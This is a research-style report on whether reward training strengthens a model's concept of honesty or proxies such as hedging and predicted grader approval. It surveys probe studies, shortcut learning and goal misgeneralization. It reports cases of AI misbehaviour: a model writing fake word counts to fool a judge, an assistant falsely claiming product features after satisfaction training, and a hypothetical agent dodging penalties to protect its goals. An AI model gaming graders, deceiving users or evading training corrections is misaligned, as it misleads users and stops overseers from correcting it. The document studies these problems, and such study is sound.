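# What Gradient Descent Reinforces: Proxies or the Concept Behind Them

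## The question and why training data alone does not settle it

Developers use gradient descent to train neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output, in many small steps. Each step moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the error on a batch of examples. A language model is usually trained this way in at least two phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, which is much shorter, developers train it towards a behaviour they have chosen, such as giving helpful or honest answers.

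By the time fine-tuning begins, the model has often learned a good deal about the concept its developers care about. Human writing is full of honesty and lying, and telling them apart helps the model predict it. So when developers reward answers that look honest, it is not obvious what the training strengthens. It may tie the model's answers to its existing concept of honesty. It may instead tie them to a proxy, a different property that happens to accompany honesty in the training examples, or to a prediction of what the grader (the person, program or second model that assigns rewards) will approve. All of these can produce the same answers during training and quite different ones afterwards.

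This report uses one example throughout: a pretrained model that developers reward whenever a grader judges its answer honest. An answer counts as honest if it reports the model's best estimate and any doubts the model has about it, so an honest answer can still be wrong. Three features could drive the behaviour that earns the reward: the model's own concept of honesty, surface marks such as hedging and citing sources, and a prediction of the grader's verdict.

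OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a real case close to this one. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its main answer with a "confession", a report on whether the answer had met its instructions. A separate reward model scored the confession for honesty alone, with no answer key. The main answers in the same project include a good example of a surface mark. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model, asked for sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, learned to write "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled a judge that was bad at counting.

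### What one training step changes

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and produces an answer by drawing one word at a time from those probabilities. Each step of pretraining raises the probability of the word that actually came next in the text. In reward training, the model produces several answers to the same question without being given the right words, and a grader gives each answer a number, the reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) explains that GRPO, a common reward-training algorithm, then compares each answer's reward with the average for its group and reinforces the answers above that average.

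In the gradient step, the training program computes how a tiny change to each weight would alter the probability of those answers, then shifts the weight slightly to make the better answers likelier and the worse ones less likely. How far a weight moves depends on how much it influences the answers. The calculation includes no measure of honesty. The step tends to strengthen whatever led the model to hedge, whether that was a path from an internal signal of high uncertainty or a habit of hedging.

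In the usual set-up, the reward is a number that goes to the training program, which uses it to adjust the model's weights. The number is not one of the model's inputs, so the word "reward" is misleading if it suggests a treat that the model receives and comes to want. A model could still end up steering towards whatever earns reward, but that is only one possible outcome of training, and we would need evidence that it had happened. People disagree about how common this is. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* contrasts the views of the writer Gwern, who thinks a broad range of algorithms produce this outcome, and the researcher Alex Turner, who thinks the conditions for it are narrow.

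### Having a concept and acting on it

While a network processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Here, a model represents a concept if one can read the concept from those numbers. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a simple function (typically a weighted sum of activations) that they fit on labelled examples and then try on new ones.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, fitted such probes to detect deception in models' responses. The probes did no better than chance on models of 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion, and passed 90% on the reasoning versions. So the larger models represent something that correlates with deception, and they seem to represent it in many directions. The researchers repeatedly removed the directions they had found and searched again, and they found 20 directions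 that encode deception in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two larger ones.

None of this establishes that the models' answers depend on any of those directions. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a toy network that takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*. One internal unit computes *i* + *j*, another computes *i* + *j* + *k*, and a third holds *k*. The output copies the unit with the full sum. A probe can read *i* + *j* perfectly from the unit that computes it, but overwriting that unit with any other number does not change the output.

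The gap also appears in real models. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", with another language model as judge. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B (a small open model from Meta) could name the capitals of 187 former states in the test set, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. After 120 steps with a strict judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them. The judge was so strict that it rejected "Rome" for the Roman Republic despite giving that answer a 0.96 probability of being correct. The model could still name most of the capitals when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", correctly answering 94% of the questions it had refused.

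In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found something similar, and more worrying for honesty, in a simulated shopping assistant. They compared a Llama model before and after training for user satisfaction. When the assistant's data showed that a product lacked a feature the customer wanted, the model claimed the feature anyway in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When the data didn't show whether the product had the feature, the rate of false claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped being committed to reporting the truth, more than it had become confused about it. They estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, not from its activations, so their measure of belief is also a measure of behaviour.

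### Four training answers and two separating cases

The table below gives invented data for the running example. "Own estimate" stands for what the model represents internally, whatever it writes.

| | Answer | Own estimate | Honest? | Hedge or source? | Would the grader approve? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | "I believe it's Canberra; the government's site lists it." | Canberra | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
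| Training | "Sydney." | Canberra | no | no | no | 0 |
| Training | "Perhaps around 1640, though accounts differ." | about 1640, unsure | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Training | "1652, without question." | about 1640, unsure | no | no | no | 0 |
| Case A | "Line three adds up wrongly." | the same; the grader can redo the sum | yes | **no** | yes | not in training |
| Case B | "The tests seem to have passed, going by the log." | they failed; the grader cannot see the log | **no** | yes | yes | not in training |

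On the four training answers, the three feature columns match each other and the reward, so forty thousand more answers of the same kind would not help tell the features apart. Cases A and B are separating cases, which are inputs on which the candidate features differ. A model that relies on its concept of honesty will give the blunt answer in A and avoid the false one in B. A model that relies on surface marks will avoid the blunt answer and give the false one. A model that relies on predicting the grader's verdict will be willing to give both.

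Case B is hard to build. Developers need a question that would fool the grader but not them, and if they had enough such questions, they could just fix the grader. OpenAI makes a similar point about confessions: if developers knew for certain that a model had broken a rule, they could penalise the violation directly.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem. A training pipeline is underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The usual safeguard of testing on held-out data does not distinguish between these predictors, because the features that were correlated in training are still correlated in the test examples.

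The simplest illustration from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is still susceptible and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so case counts from those weeks determine only that difference. For example, the growth rate is 0.3 both when β = 0.5 and D = 5 and when β = 0.4 and D = 10. But the model predicts that the five-day disease will peak with about 23% of the population infected at once, and the ten-day disease with about 40%. When they fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

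A second case, from genetics, bears more directly on proxies. Many genetic variants occur together so reliably that it is hard to tell from the data which ones affect a trait and which are only correlated with those that do. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each using different representatives from the same clusters of variants. The predictors performed about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied widely on people outside that group and was only weakly correlated with performance on the British data (a rank correlation of 0.135).

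D'Amour and colleagues also tested large networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, and fine-tuned 30 more from a single pretrained checkpoint, which is closer to a language model's situation. Within each group, accuracy on the standard test varied by only about a tenth of a percentage point. They still report that both kinds of model were underspecified in ways that matter once the images change.

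They distinguish this from a structural conflict, where the training data favour the wrong feature. For example, a classifier learned to rely on the ink markings that doctors had drawn around suspicious skin lesions. Since the markings reflected some of the doctors' judgment, using them really was the best way to score well. Graders can create the same conflict. *Honesty Is a Race* considers a model that must say whether a program is correct. The grader can confirm "buggy" by running a counterexample, but it can check "correct" only with its tests, so it rewards "correct" for every faulty program that the tests miss. If the training set includes such programs, predicting the grader's verdict fits the rewards better than honesty does, so the two no longer tie as they do in the table.

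When several predictors fit the training data equally well, D'Amour and colleagues describe the choice among them as arbitrary. It is arbitrary as far as the data go, but in every run the starting weights and the way gradient descent changes them determine which predictor the model learns. The question is whether these favour the concept over its proxies.

### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence is the model's behaviour in cases where the proxy and the concept differ. For example, a tester can remove the hedge from an honest answer without changing its content, then check whether the model still prefers it to a lie. D'Amour and colleagues call such matched tests contrastive evaluations. A good result rules out only the features that the test separated, so the model may still rely on another proxy.

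Measurements inside the model can help, but they also need cases that separate the proxy from the concept. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. In the ally conversations, the truth and the answer the game prescribes always coincide, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be measuring either. When Jayabahu tried such a probe on a model that reward training had taught to lie to rivals, it scored 0.006 on the rival conversations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Its ranking was almost exactly reversed. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, though they also had about twice as many examples. The truth could therefore still be read from the activations, but because the prompt stated the bit outright, this does not show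 that the model used it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats the general difficulty as the same problem the model poses, since a probe can also learn something that merely correlates with truth.

To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reviews work on BERT, an older language model, in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from the activations and measured how well the model still matched verbs to nouns. Researchers could likewise erase the representation of honesty from the fine-tuned model and check whether it still answers honestly. If it stopped, that would be strong evidence that the model uses the representation. A null result would be harder to interpret because, as *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language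 Model Performance?* (2022) points out, a model may hold two copies of the same information, and the experimenter may have changed the one it does not use. This is a concern here because one model had nearly 100 directions for deception.

People who expect different results from such tests disagree about what training does. On the concept view, training most easily ties the behaviour to the concept itself, because the model learned that concept in pretraining and can already use it. On the proxy view, training most easily ties the behaviour to one or more features that accompany the concept, since these often fit the data equally well and may be easier to learn. On the grader view, training eventually ties the behaviour to the model's prediction of what the grader will approve, because that prediction continues to fit the rewards even where the grader is wrong.

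## The view that training strengthens the concept the model already has

The researcher John Wentworth set out an early version of the concept view in *Alignment By Default* (2020), an essay about human values, a much bigger concept than honesty.

### Learn the concept first, then locate it

Wentworth asks whether a system trained only on prediction will learn human values in a usable form and, if it does, whether later training on human feedback will use them.

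Wentworth approaches the first question through an extreme case, a computer that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would predict everything those people did, so in a sense it would contain their values. But nobody could point to the part that holds them, so nobody could train another system to rely on that part. Besides predicting well, a system therefore needs what Wentworth calls a simple embedding of the values, meaning that someone could read them from something like a single neuron or a single direction in the activations. Image networks have such embeddings for trees, and researchers find them across a range of designs and datasets. Wentworth gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will end up with one for human values.

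The second stage looks less promising, because any way of collecting data on what people want measures a proxy. Ratings, for instance, measure what raters approve of, so a learner that fits them perfectly has learned to model the raters. Wentworth's way around this depends on the ratings being noisy enough that they fit the raters' real values about as well as they fit the rating process. A learner that already has a model of human values can then score well just by using it. As he puts it, the system "uses an actual model of human values as a proxy for our proxy".

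In the running example, the outcome depends on the kind of error the grader makes. If it misjudges the odd answer at random, the model has no pattern to learn, and honesty remains the best guide to the reward. But if it approves every false answer that cites a source, a model can get more reward by learning that pattern. Wentworth says the data must be good enough to single out the values but too poor to reveal how people collected it. He warns that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions, and he expects most objectives people actually use not to meet them.

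Wentworth gives the second stage a 10–20% chance of working if the first one does. With a 70% chance for the first stage, his overall estimate is about 10%, and he roughly halves that for the long term. So even in this early case for the concept view, he thinks training will probably fail to strengthen the concept. A reader commented below the essay that a good predictor would also have concepts of what various groups of people *say* about values, and that these would fit human feedback better. Wentworth agreed, and said this was why he expected the path to fail.

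These figures are guesses from 2020 about human values as a whole. The odds may be better for honesty, which is narrower and which graders can at least partly check. But the second stage has the same weak point, because a model that knows what honesty is will also know what people tend to call honest.

### The diamond story

Alex Turner traced the idea through individual weight updates in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). It is a story about training an AI that makes lots of diamonds, and he says he invented the details. He chose diamonds to avoid the complications of human values. The AI in the story kills everyone, but Turner still counts the outcome as a success because he is only asking whether training can produce an AI that cares about diamonds rather than about something that tends to accompany them.

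The agent starts as a large network trained to predict images, text and other data. It then learns to control a robot body by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Turner supposes that by this point the network has a concept of "diamond" that it uses to predict what will happen around it. Reward training begins only after this. The agent earns reward for getting near a diamond, at first by walking up to one and later by winning a game of chess or solving a maze.

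Each batch of experience includes moments when the agent approached the diamond and moments when it didn't. Many different weight changes would make approaching more likely. Turner claims that, for a network that already detects diamonds, one of the most direct is the change he writes as "IF diamond seen, THEN move towards it". Using a property that the network doesn't yet represent would take a larger change. He also expects that the more strongly the network registers a diamond nearby, the more it will favour approaching. The network would then favour approaching the most typical diamonds most strongly, so nobody would have to decide how pure a diamond must be to count.

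The same update could also strengthen "go to gems", "go to shiny objects" or "go to objects". To prevent this, the trainers in the story replace the diamond with other things and penalise the agent when it approaches them.

A made-up calculation shows why the swaps matter. Suppose the network has three features, "diamond", "gem" and "shiny", each with a weight that starts at zero. The agent's pull towards an object is the sum of the weights on the features that apply to it. Each rewarded approach raises those weights by 0.1, and each penalised approach lowers them by 0.1.

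After ten rewarded approaches to diamonds, all three weights are at 1. The pull towards a diamond is 3, and the pull towards a ruby, which is a shiny gem, is 2, so the agent will go to rubies too. If each rewarded approach to a diamond is instead followed, from the start, by a penalised approach to a ruby, the weights on "gem" and "shiny" go up and down by the same amount and finish at 0. The weight on "diamond" still reaches 1, but rubies end up with no pull.

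This result depends on several assumptions in Turner's story, and the same arithmetic shows what happens when each one fails:

- **The concept exists.** Without a "diamond" feature, the other two weights cancel out and the agent has no pull towards anything, at least until training builds a new feature.
- **The concept is active when the agent decides what to do.** The weight on an inactive feature doesn't move. A network might have an excellent concept of diamonds that it uses to predict captions for photographs, but that stays off while it steers the robot.
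- **Few other active features separate the rewarded cases from the penalised ones.** Suppose the network also registers whether a trainer is watching, and the trainers only watch when there's a diamond. The weight on "trainer watching" would rise exactly as fast as the weight on "diamond".
- **The agent is not yet reasoning about its training.** An agent that likes shiny things and knows about the penalties could walk past the ruby to protect its preferences. It would never receive the penalty, so the weight on "shiny" would stay where it was.

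The third assumption is probably the most doubtful. Turner expects few rivals to the diamond concept, because a rival would have to be simple, already active in the network and right in nearly all cases. Critics such as Nate Soares disagree; Soares expects training to leave a collection of proxies instead. Turner secures the fourth assumption by running the swaps before the agent can plan over many steps or knows that it is in training.

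For honesty, the swaps would mean rewarding blunt true answers and penalising carefully hedged false ones. This is harder than the diamond case because a trainer can see whether there is a diamond in the room, but a grader often can't see whether an answer matches the model's own estimate, as in case B. The timing also makes it harder, because a language model has usually read about reward training before its own begins. Developers therefore can't count on its ignorance and have to hope that it doesn't act on what it knows.

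Even if everything goes well, Turner expects the finished agent to also have weaker pulls towards power, reward, winning games and human approval. The rest of his story depends on the early diamond concept keeping its role in the agent's motivation as the agent becomes more capable. He lists the formation of the concept, and of the motivation built on it, among the major open questions.

### Whether the concept will be there to find

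Both arguments rely on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that a wide variety of learning systems will converge on roughly the same concepts. Wentworth describes an abstraction as a summary that keeps whatever is relevant to distant things and drops the rest. The exact position of each molecule in a tree is almost useless for predicting anything far away, because noise drowns out its effects, but an observer who knows that the object is a tree can infer a good deal about other trees. A network can't track the molecules, so it predicts better by using the summary. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) connects learning with compression more generally, and notes that one useful way to compress data is to represent the process that generated it.

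Honesty seems like a plausible natural abstraction. Whether a character is lying affects what they say next, whether their story stays consistent and how other people treat them later. People can also usually learn the concept from a few examples without a formal definition, which was one rough test for natural abstractions in the discussion of Wentworth's essay.

The forum essay *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that when systems share concepts, it is almost always because the systems themselves are similar. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue". The essay's main illustration is a game on a grid of 36 pixels. The player moves a cursor and flips pixels between black and white, scoring a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white one in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory could store the right action for every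 pixel without using the concept of a half, but a program that has to be short would need that concept. If the score depended on the outer rim and the middle square, the short program would use those categories instead of "top half".

The hypothesis seems to require that systems have similar sensors, surroundings, constraints and goals. According to the essay, this brings it dangerously close to the trivial claim that identical systems will share concepts.

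A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments, accepting that the systems must face mostly the same environment but rejecting the other conditions for systems that are capable enough. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, for instance, but came to use both concepts as their capabilities grew. The defender's central argument is that a system that reasons without abstractions will need enormous amounts of computing power or data, while one that uses a simple summary that doesn't match the world will make mistakes. Reasoning that is both efficient and correct has to use the natural abstractions, so highly capable systems should end up using them. The defender considers the pixel game a weak counterexample because its players need only one narrow skill. The defender also said that a failure to converge among generally capable systems with different goals or constraints would count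 against the hypothesis.

This dispute matters less for language models than it first appears. Another commenter pointed out that if both players shared one board, each would have to learn the other's categories to predict its moves. A language model is in much the same position, because the people who wrote its training text had a concept of honesty, and the model needs something like that concept to predict what they wrote. This would be true even if no other kind of mind had any use for honesty.

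The model's version of a concept may still be complex, or differ from ours in borderline cases. Two networks could agree that an oak is a tree but disagree about saplings, logs and plastic Christmas trees. Likewise, a model might agree with its developers that a plain lie is deceptive but disagree about flattery or misleading truths. Boxo and colleagues found nearly 100 deception directions in two models, whereas Wentworth had in mind a single neuron or direction.

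Some people reject the hypothesis altogether. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI, expects AI systems to use concepts fundamentally alien to ours, at least where it matters. Wentworth says that if he believed this, he too would find a 99% probability of doom reasonable. Wentworth's own relative optimism therefore depends heavily on natural abstraction.

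### Attaching value to the concept directly

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, proposes a variant in which gradient descent doesn't have to find the concept. His *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023) concerns a future AI with a world model, which produces thoughts, and a separate value function, which scores them. The AI acts on thoughts that score well.

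Byrnes asks you to imagine that the person you most admire tells you the moon is awesome, and you are completely won over, so the concept "the moon" now has a high value for you. In his simple model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts, so anything that involves the moon becomes more attractive, from moon-themed trading cards to a career as an astronaut. You would also be very upset if a villain planned to blow it up. People can clearly feel this way about the moon, even though it makes little sense to call it good or bad in itself.

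He proposes to do the same to an AI. Developers would let it learn from human language until it had the concept "human flourishing", find the activations that correspond to it, and set their value extremely high. They might set the value of everything else to zero. The AI would then favour plans that strongly activated the concept.

With this method, the developers choose where the value goes, so a proxy can't end up valued just because it fits the rewards as well as the concept does. But they still have to find the right activations, and they could mistake a proxy for the concept. If they look for whatever is active when someone in a video says "human flourishing", they might find the concept, or they might find "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'". Before making the edit, Byrnes would check when the candidate neurons are active and what they connect to.

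Honesty would be a harder target than flourishing. Byrnes describes what he calls a first-person problem with the alternative concept "I am being corrigible & helpful", where "corrigible" means willing to accept correction. To find the activations for the AI's own sincere helpfulness, developers would have to catch it being sincerely helpful, and they can't judge from its behaviour whether it is sincere. The same problem applies to an AI's own honesty. Stories about honest people might reveal only its concept of honesty in others.

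The plan has other gaps. It works only if the AI understands the concept before it becomes willing and able to resist the edit. As the AI learns more, the loosely connected associations behind "human flourishing" may also stop fitting together, and the developers would have no control over what it valued after that. Byrnes calls the plan mediocre and says he doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future. He is still more optimistic than people who expect an advanced AI to end up with an essentially random goal.

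### Breeders, genomes and networks

A common argument against all of these proposals compares gradient descent to natural selection. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that evolution selected humans purely for reproductive fitness, yet humans use contraception. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* (2026) replies that AI developers are more like dog breeders. Breeders choose the conditions their animals live in and the traits they select, much as developers choose the training data and the rewards. The results with dogs are fairly reassuring. Dogs have lower levels of stress hormones than wolves, and many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

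The more important part of the argument is that a genome contains no concept of what the selection is for. Humans took thousands of years to arrive at the idea of genetic fitness, so evolution could not attach their motives to it. Breeders face a similar limit, since nothing in a dog's genome encodes "what people want from a companion". Neural networks do hold concepts like these, which gives training something to attach behaviour to. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, can define genetic fitness or list the traits that people might want in a better dog. Training can also attach the behaviour more precisely, because gradient descent adjusts every weight in a calculated direction, whereas breeders have to wait for a useful mutation.

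This is a good reply to the evolution analogy, but on its own it supports only the first of Turner's assumptions, that the concept exists. The essay concedes this. A pretrained model could know its developers' principles thoroughly and still play a hostile character.

As evidence that training can make the connection, the essay describes models trained to talk to people in psychological distress. These models often recognise a user's irrational beliefs and gently question them. Their most common failure is to go along with the delusion, which the essay attributes to a competing objective of making conversations enjoyable. One would expect this if training had tied behaviour to the model's understanding of the user, but a model that had only learned which replies graders like in such conversations could behave the same way.

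The same problem affects a broader case for optimism. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, a late-2025 essay by agarriga, argues that "intent-alignment", in which an AI tries to do what people intend, "is basically happening". The classic worry was that heavy optimisation of proxies would produce AIs with values that humans don't share, but agarriga sees models that are "really nice and somewhat naive". That is some evidence against the most pessimistic forms of the proxy view, under which one might have expected strange behaviour by now. However, following the concept and following the grader rarely lead to different behaviour in ordinary conversations, so good behaviour there can't show which one a model is following.

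### Predictions for the separating cases

In the running example, the concept view predicts the blunt correction in case A and a truthful report of the failed tests in case B.

If training has mostly connected the answers to an existing concept, honesty should also carry over to subjects that never came up in training. A model rewarded for honest answers about capitals and dates should become more honest about its own code. It should need relatively few examples, because they only have to locate the concept, not teach it. Its remaining errors should cluster where its concept of honesty is unclear, such as statements that are true but misleading. They should not be especially common where the grader can't detect dishonesty.

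The view allows for imperfect behaviour, because Turner's agent has weaker motives alongside its main one. It would be compatible with an occasional hedged falsehood, but not with a regular preference for hedged falsehoods over blunt truths.

The prediction for case B also assumes that such cases are rare in training. If the grader regularly rewards false reports that it can't check, then by Wentworth's own argument, training will favour a model of the grader.

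## The view that training strengthens a collection of proxies

Nate Soares replied to Turner's diamond story soon after it was published, with a pessimistic version of the proxy view. He doubts that the finished agent would fill the world with diamonds, and he isn't sure it would care about diamonds at all.

### Soares's reply to the diamond story

Soares expects that, unless the trainers are very careful, the rewards will leave the agent with many partial goals, such as glittering things, stones cut in a particular style, or being near a diamond rather than there being one. He thinks the chess games and mazes in Turner's story make this worse, because the agent has to learn to think to succeed at them, so the rewards also strengthen goals related to understanding the world or using its memory efficiently.

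In training, all of these goals lead to the diamond. Later, the agent becomes smart enough to reflect on its goals and settle the conflicts between them, and Soares thinks the result depends heavily on how it does this. The best outcome by its final standards would probably be a universe full of something other than diamond, even if one of the original goals was about diamonds.

Turner asked why Soares had written "rather than" instead of "in addition to", since he expected the agent to have other motives alongside the diamond one. He agreed that the diamond motive might not form properly and called this one of his main worries, but he thought fairly simple interventions would probably prevent that failure. If the motive did form and was strong, it would count against any plan that led to fewer diamonds, including a plan to adopt new goals. The agent could also use different resources to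 satisfy different motives. For example, one kind of comet might be better for making staples and another for diamonds.

An invented calculation shows that the same goals can lead to either outcome. Suppose the agent scores a plan by giving 3 points for each diamond and 1 point for each glittering object, and that a kilogram of matter makes either one diamond or five glass beads. The diamond also glitters, so it scores 4, while the five beads score 5 in total. The highest-scoring plan therefore turns all the matter into beads, even though the agent values a diamond more than any other single object it could make.

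Now suppose each goal has diminishing returns, so the agent takes the square root of the number of diamonds and of the number of glittering objects before applying the same weights. If it can divide one kilogram of matter as finely as it likes, its best plan puts about 87% into diamonds.

Soares therefore needs to show either that proxies form in place of the diamond motive, not just alongside it, or that the agent combines its goals in a way that lets a substitute that is easier to get crowd out the diamonds. Turner needs the diamond motive to form, be strong, and keep its influence when the agent resolves conflicts between its goals. He admits that this last step needs much more work, perhaps a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

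A mixture of motives would probably do less harm to honesty, because an answer can usually be both honest and hedged. A model with both motives would hedge too much, but the motives would conflict only in cases like A and B.

### Why a cheap proxy would be enough

The general argument for the proxy view starts from the fact that almost anything a trainer might reward is correlated with many other features. Honest answers, for example, tend to hedge, cite sources and avoid boasting. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why a proxy may be easier to learn than the real goal. The proxy may depend on simpler features, and it may come up more often, which gives the learner more frequent feedback.

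Once the model has learned a feature that works, training does little to make it learn another. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) notes that the usual measure of error for classifiers encourages networks to stop learning after they find a simple predictor. With GRPO, the update can vanish altogether. If all the model's answers to a question earn the same reward, none is above average and there is nothing to reinforce. A model that had learned to hedge and cite sources could therefore earn full reward on every training question without training ever making its answers depend on honesty.

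*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as data compression. It measures a rule by the bits needed to describe it plus the bits needed to record the labels once the rule is known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule based on hedging takes 20 bits to describe and one based on honesty takes 200. If the hedging rule is wrong 5% of the time, correcting it takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the honesty rule has the smaller total after about 630 examples. If the hedging rule is never wrong in training, its total stays smaller however much data there is.

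On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks followed the same path from one feature to the next as an ideal compressor. More data can therefore help, but only if it reveals the proxy's mistakes.

### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Much of the evidence for this argument comes from image networks. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a "shortcut" if it works on new examples from the same source as the training data but fails on examples from elsewhere. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, position or, because the moons were smaller, the number of white pixels. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because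 it had learned to use position.

Which proxies are easy to learn also depends on the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, a standard design for images that applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have learned this shortcut.

They give examples of similar failures in more realistic settings. Classifiers that recognised cows on grass failed to recognise them on a beach. A system for detecting pneumonia did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, so identifying the hospital was enough to make reasonably accurate predictions.

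These examples show that networks often use proxies, but they don't show how strong the tendency is when a better feature is also present. It is hard to say how much simpler "grass" is than "cow" in a photograph.

### When the better feature goes unused

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they could measure this. They define a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes using that feature alone. In the simplest case, all the positive examples lie to the right of zero on a line and all the negative ones to the left, so one cut is enough. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands along the line, so separating them takes four cuts.

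One dataset gave each example 50 features, one simple and 49 complex (5-slab), any of which could predict the label perfectly on its own. To test which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values between examples so that it no longer matched the label. When they shuffled the simple feature, the network's ranking of the examples fell to chance. When they shuffled all 49 complex features, the ranking stayed perfect. The result was the same for a network with 2,000 hidden units and 249 complex features. Networks were able to learn the complex features, since they did so and reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one before training.

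The team then tried images, putting a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car for one class and a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck for the other. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. Replacing the vehicle with one from the wrong class had no effect, although one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

In the most striking experiment, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each of the 49 complex features, now with seven bands, predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. They also got at least 98% of their training examples right, which the simple feature alone could not achieve, so they had apparently memorised many of the exceptions without using any complex feature. By Marty and colleagues' reasoning, enough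 data should eventually make a complex feature worth learning. This dataset did not, even though it was large enough to teach the complex features on their own.

Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings hold more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that demonstrations of this kind use partly synthetic data because features are easier to define there. Honesty and hedging don't come separated like two halves of a picture, and nobody has counted how many cuts each would need.

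### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on proxies in reward training uses a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. After training, they put the coin in random places.

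The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent stays competent in the new setting but appears to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. The reward was correct throughout, but it never distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end.

The agent did collect many coins, since they often lay in its path. In a later run, reported in *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that the small difference may just reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues' agent also missed fewer coins than a policy that couldn't see them, so the coin may have weakly influenced its behavior.

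They also looked at which proxy the agent had learned. Their training method has two parts, an "actor" that chooses the moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. The estimates were highest just before the wall. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right all 114 times it reached it. The critic's estimates were tied to the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. This fits Soares's picture of a collection of proxies better than it fits the idea of a single substitute goal.

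In another of their games, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting keys was always worthwhile. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, though half the keys were useless. The agent treated collecting keys, which had been a means to the reward, as something like a goal.

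In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level during training, the agent learned to find them anywhere. A few training cases that separate a proxy from the goal can therefore make an agent rely much less on the proxy, if trainers know which proxy to separate. In a maze game with cheese as the goal, however, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using the cheese's usual location until it had varied over a fairly large region.

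### Both goals in one maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023) studies one of these maze networks and bears on whether training strengthens proxies rather than the intended concept, or in addition to it. The agent had only seen cheese in a five-by-five region at the top right. In about 5,000 test mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and that corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

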